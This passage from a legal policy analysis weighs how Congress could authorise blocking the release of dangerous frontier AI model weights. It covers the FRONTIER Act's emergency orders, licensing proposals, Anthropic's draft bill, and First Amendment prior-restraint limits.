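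Congress might also restrict publication without mentioning it. *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*, from the Office of Rep. Lieu, describes a bill that would require large developers to keep the technical ability to cut off users and shut a model down completely. A developer cannot do this once it has published the model's weights, so the requirement could amount to a ban on publishing for any company it covered. It would generally cover companies that earn at least $500 million a year from such systems, which would leave out many that give their models away. Because the ban would only be implied, it would also be open to the objection that Congress had not clearly authorised it.

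### What legal scholars recommend

Mark and Scher want Congress to grant the power expressly and define it narrowly. They expect that whether courts strike down a licensing system will depend on how specific it is. Developers would have to argue that a model would be safe before they began developing it, and regulators would then control training, online access and the release of weights. The closest precedent is nuclear power, where a company needs one permission to build a reactor and another to operate it. Licensing would give regulators months to examine a model that they would otherwise first hear about at short notice.

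Slow rulemaking may be the largest obstacle to a system for stopping the publication of model weights at short notice, because models improve faster than agencies can write rules. Congress could reduce the problem by putting the main standards in the statute and giving the responsible agency fixed deadlines for applying them.

Mark and Scher also advise regulators to specify what a laboratory is entitled to and when that entitlement begins. Constitutional due process protects a permission someone already holds more than one they hope to receive. If the statute made clear that a laboratory had no right to release a model before approval, the government would have to provide less procedure when refusing approval. But if publishing weights is speech, the right to publish comes from the First Amendment, and Congress cannot remove it by statute.

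Writing in Lawfare, Vagle advises building First Amendment protections into any licensing of weights. This is sensible while it remains uncertain whether courts will treat weights as speech. If they do, they could strike down a statute that lacks these protections. Including the protections would lose the government little, even if courts decided that weights are not speech. The safeguards from *Freedman* are the obvious model: clear standards, a short deadline, a burden of proof on the government and a prompt decision by a judge.

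### Testing the FRONTIER Act

The July FRONTIER Act sets out its emergency power in detail, so it is possible to compare it with these recommendations.

It does well on authority and speed. The Commerce Secretary could suspend the deployment of one named model, and the order would bind the developer on receipt. It would also bind anyone who knew of the order and helped the developer break it, including a host that accepted the upload. Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) explains that the Secretary could begin with a provisional order, which would rest on a preliminary determination and expire after 45 days. The developer would normally get notice and a chance to fix the problem first, unless the danger was too imminent. A final order would last 90 days, and the Secretary could renew it only with a fresh finding. In the example, a provisional order served on Monday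 evening would give officials more than twice the three weeks they want.

The bill also defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will materially contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must do this in one of a few listed ways, such as giving help with a biological or cyber weapon that is "not publicly available". The laboratory's own tests would support a finding of catastrophic risk, but officials would still have to connect the model's attacks to harm on that scale in a single incident, and thousands of small frauds would not count as one.

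If the foreign laboratory published first, the American laboratory would argue that the phrase "not publicly available" no longer applied, because anyone could get the same help from the foreign model. The government could reply that Congress did not mean the publication of one model to allow the publication of another, because a separate exclusion for information that people can already find covers only sources "other than a foundation model".

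The bill would cover only models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and the regulator could raise this threshold but not lower it. Developers keep getting more ability from less computation, so a dangerous model might eventually fall below the threshold. The bill would also require an independent verifier that found an imminent catastrophic risk to tell the Secretary within 72 hours, but only developers with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI spending would need a verifier. A smaller developer could publish its risk report at the same time as its weights, so the report would give no early warning.

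The procedural protections are incomplete because, under *Freedman*, the government must go to court even if the developer does nothing. The Secretary would have to justify the order at an expedited hearing, as the scholars recommend, but only if the developer asked for one, and the hearing would be before the executive branch, not a judge. Judicial review would follow in the federal courts in Washington. PolicyRisk's *HR9925* adds that the Attorney General could sue there to enforce an order and that the courts would have to act quickly.

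If courts treated weights as speech and an order as an ordinary prior restraint, the standard of proof would also be a problem. The Secretary would need to find only a present or impending risk, but Justice Stewart's test requires near certainty of immediate harm. Authorisation from Congress would help the government, particularly with judges who share Justice White's view, but a statute cannot lower a constitutional standard.

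### Whether a judge should decide first

Anthropic has proposed a different procedure, according to *Anthropic drafted an AI safety bill with court-enforced release blocks* (Neely, 2026). Under a draft bill it circulated to lawmakers, the Commerce Department would ask a judge to block a release that posed an imminent risk of at least 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage. This puts the burden of going to court on the government, as *Freedman* does.

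Politico published Anthropic's draft AI safety bill on October 16, and AI safety campaigners attacked it. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, says the bill would arguably make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic promised to revise the bill (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash*).

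The criticism is partly right, because officials can now send a letter that binds a company immediately and leaves it to sue if it objects. The July FRONTIER Act would also remove options by making its emergency orders the only way for any federal official to restrict a frontier model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk. But if the existing powers are as weak against publication as they appear, the Act would be replacing doubtful powers with a sound one.

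Going to court first can be quick. The government waited one day for its order against *The Progressive*. Congress could also combine the two procedures by letting the Secretary's order take effect immediately but lapse within a few days unless the government filed suit. A judge would then review every order, and the laboratory could not upload its weights while the government's lawyers prepared their case.

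### Objections to a licensing law

CDT's objection to licensing the publication of weights applies most strongly to MONITOR, because a developer would need permission even for an advanced model that nobody had found dangerous. Mark and Scher reply that proper procedures would probably make such a system lawful, but this seems too confident, because *Freedman* concerned obscenity and not protected speech. An emergency order against one model, supported by evidence about that model, would be easier to defend than a general duty to ask permission.

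A licensing law also has to specify what happens if the agency misses its deadline. Making the developer keep waiting would let the agency block a model by doing nothing, but allowing publication would let dangerous models through when the agency is overworked. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026), a commentary on OpenAI's proposals for regulation, warns that a review requirement would bind developers only to the extent that Commerce's Center for AI Standards and Innovation has the capacity to carry it out. It suggests that government testing could be faster and more independent than a new industry of private assessors, because there are only about five leading laboratories. That favours SAFE's approach over the other two, provided that Congress pays for the staff.

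Opponents also fear that officials would use secret criteria or favour their political allies. Mondaq's *The TRUMP AMERICA AI Act*, discussing another bill, asks whether federal enforcement "could be weaponized" as administrations change. The government's recent record gives these fears some basis. Its voluntary review framework is unpublished, its June letter gave no standard, and a judge found that the Pentagon had retaliated against Anthropic for its criticism.

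Supporters answer that the alternative is to let companies judge their own products. In a September letter to Senate leaders, ARI (2026) and other advocacy organisations asked that the government, not AI companies, set binding safety standards and require independent audits. *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands* (Schiff, 2026) compares self-regulation in AI with Congress's failure to regulate social media. These are good reasons to have public standards, but they do not show that officials would apply those standards fairly.

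The July FRONTIER Act would partly guard against abuse. The Secretary would have to explain a final order in writing, state what would end it, and send every order to Congress. But the Secretary, a political appointee, could overrule the department's AI expert, and would have to apply published testing methods only if the department had published any. Congress could require the department to publish them. The department could specify which abilities count and how reliably a model must show them, but keep the test questions secret so that developers could not train models to pass.

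The remaining objection is that the law would bind American developers while foreign ones published freely, so users would switch to foreign models and the danger would remain. Mark and Scher argue that licensing would strengthen American competitiveness, because it would stop laboratories from handing valuable technology to rivals. That is plausible for a model well ahead of anything abroad, but it does not answer the objection in the 72-hour example, where the foreign laboratory has an equally strong model.

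Congress could reduce the difference by regulating American hosts, wherever the model comes from, as MacCarthy proposes. The July FRONTIER Act could cover a foreign developer that does business with Americans, and an order could then bind the developer's American host. But the order would take effect only once the government had served it on the developer, and formal service on a company in China can take months. Congress would need to allow service by email or let the Secretary send an order directly to the host.
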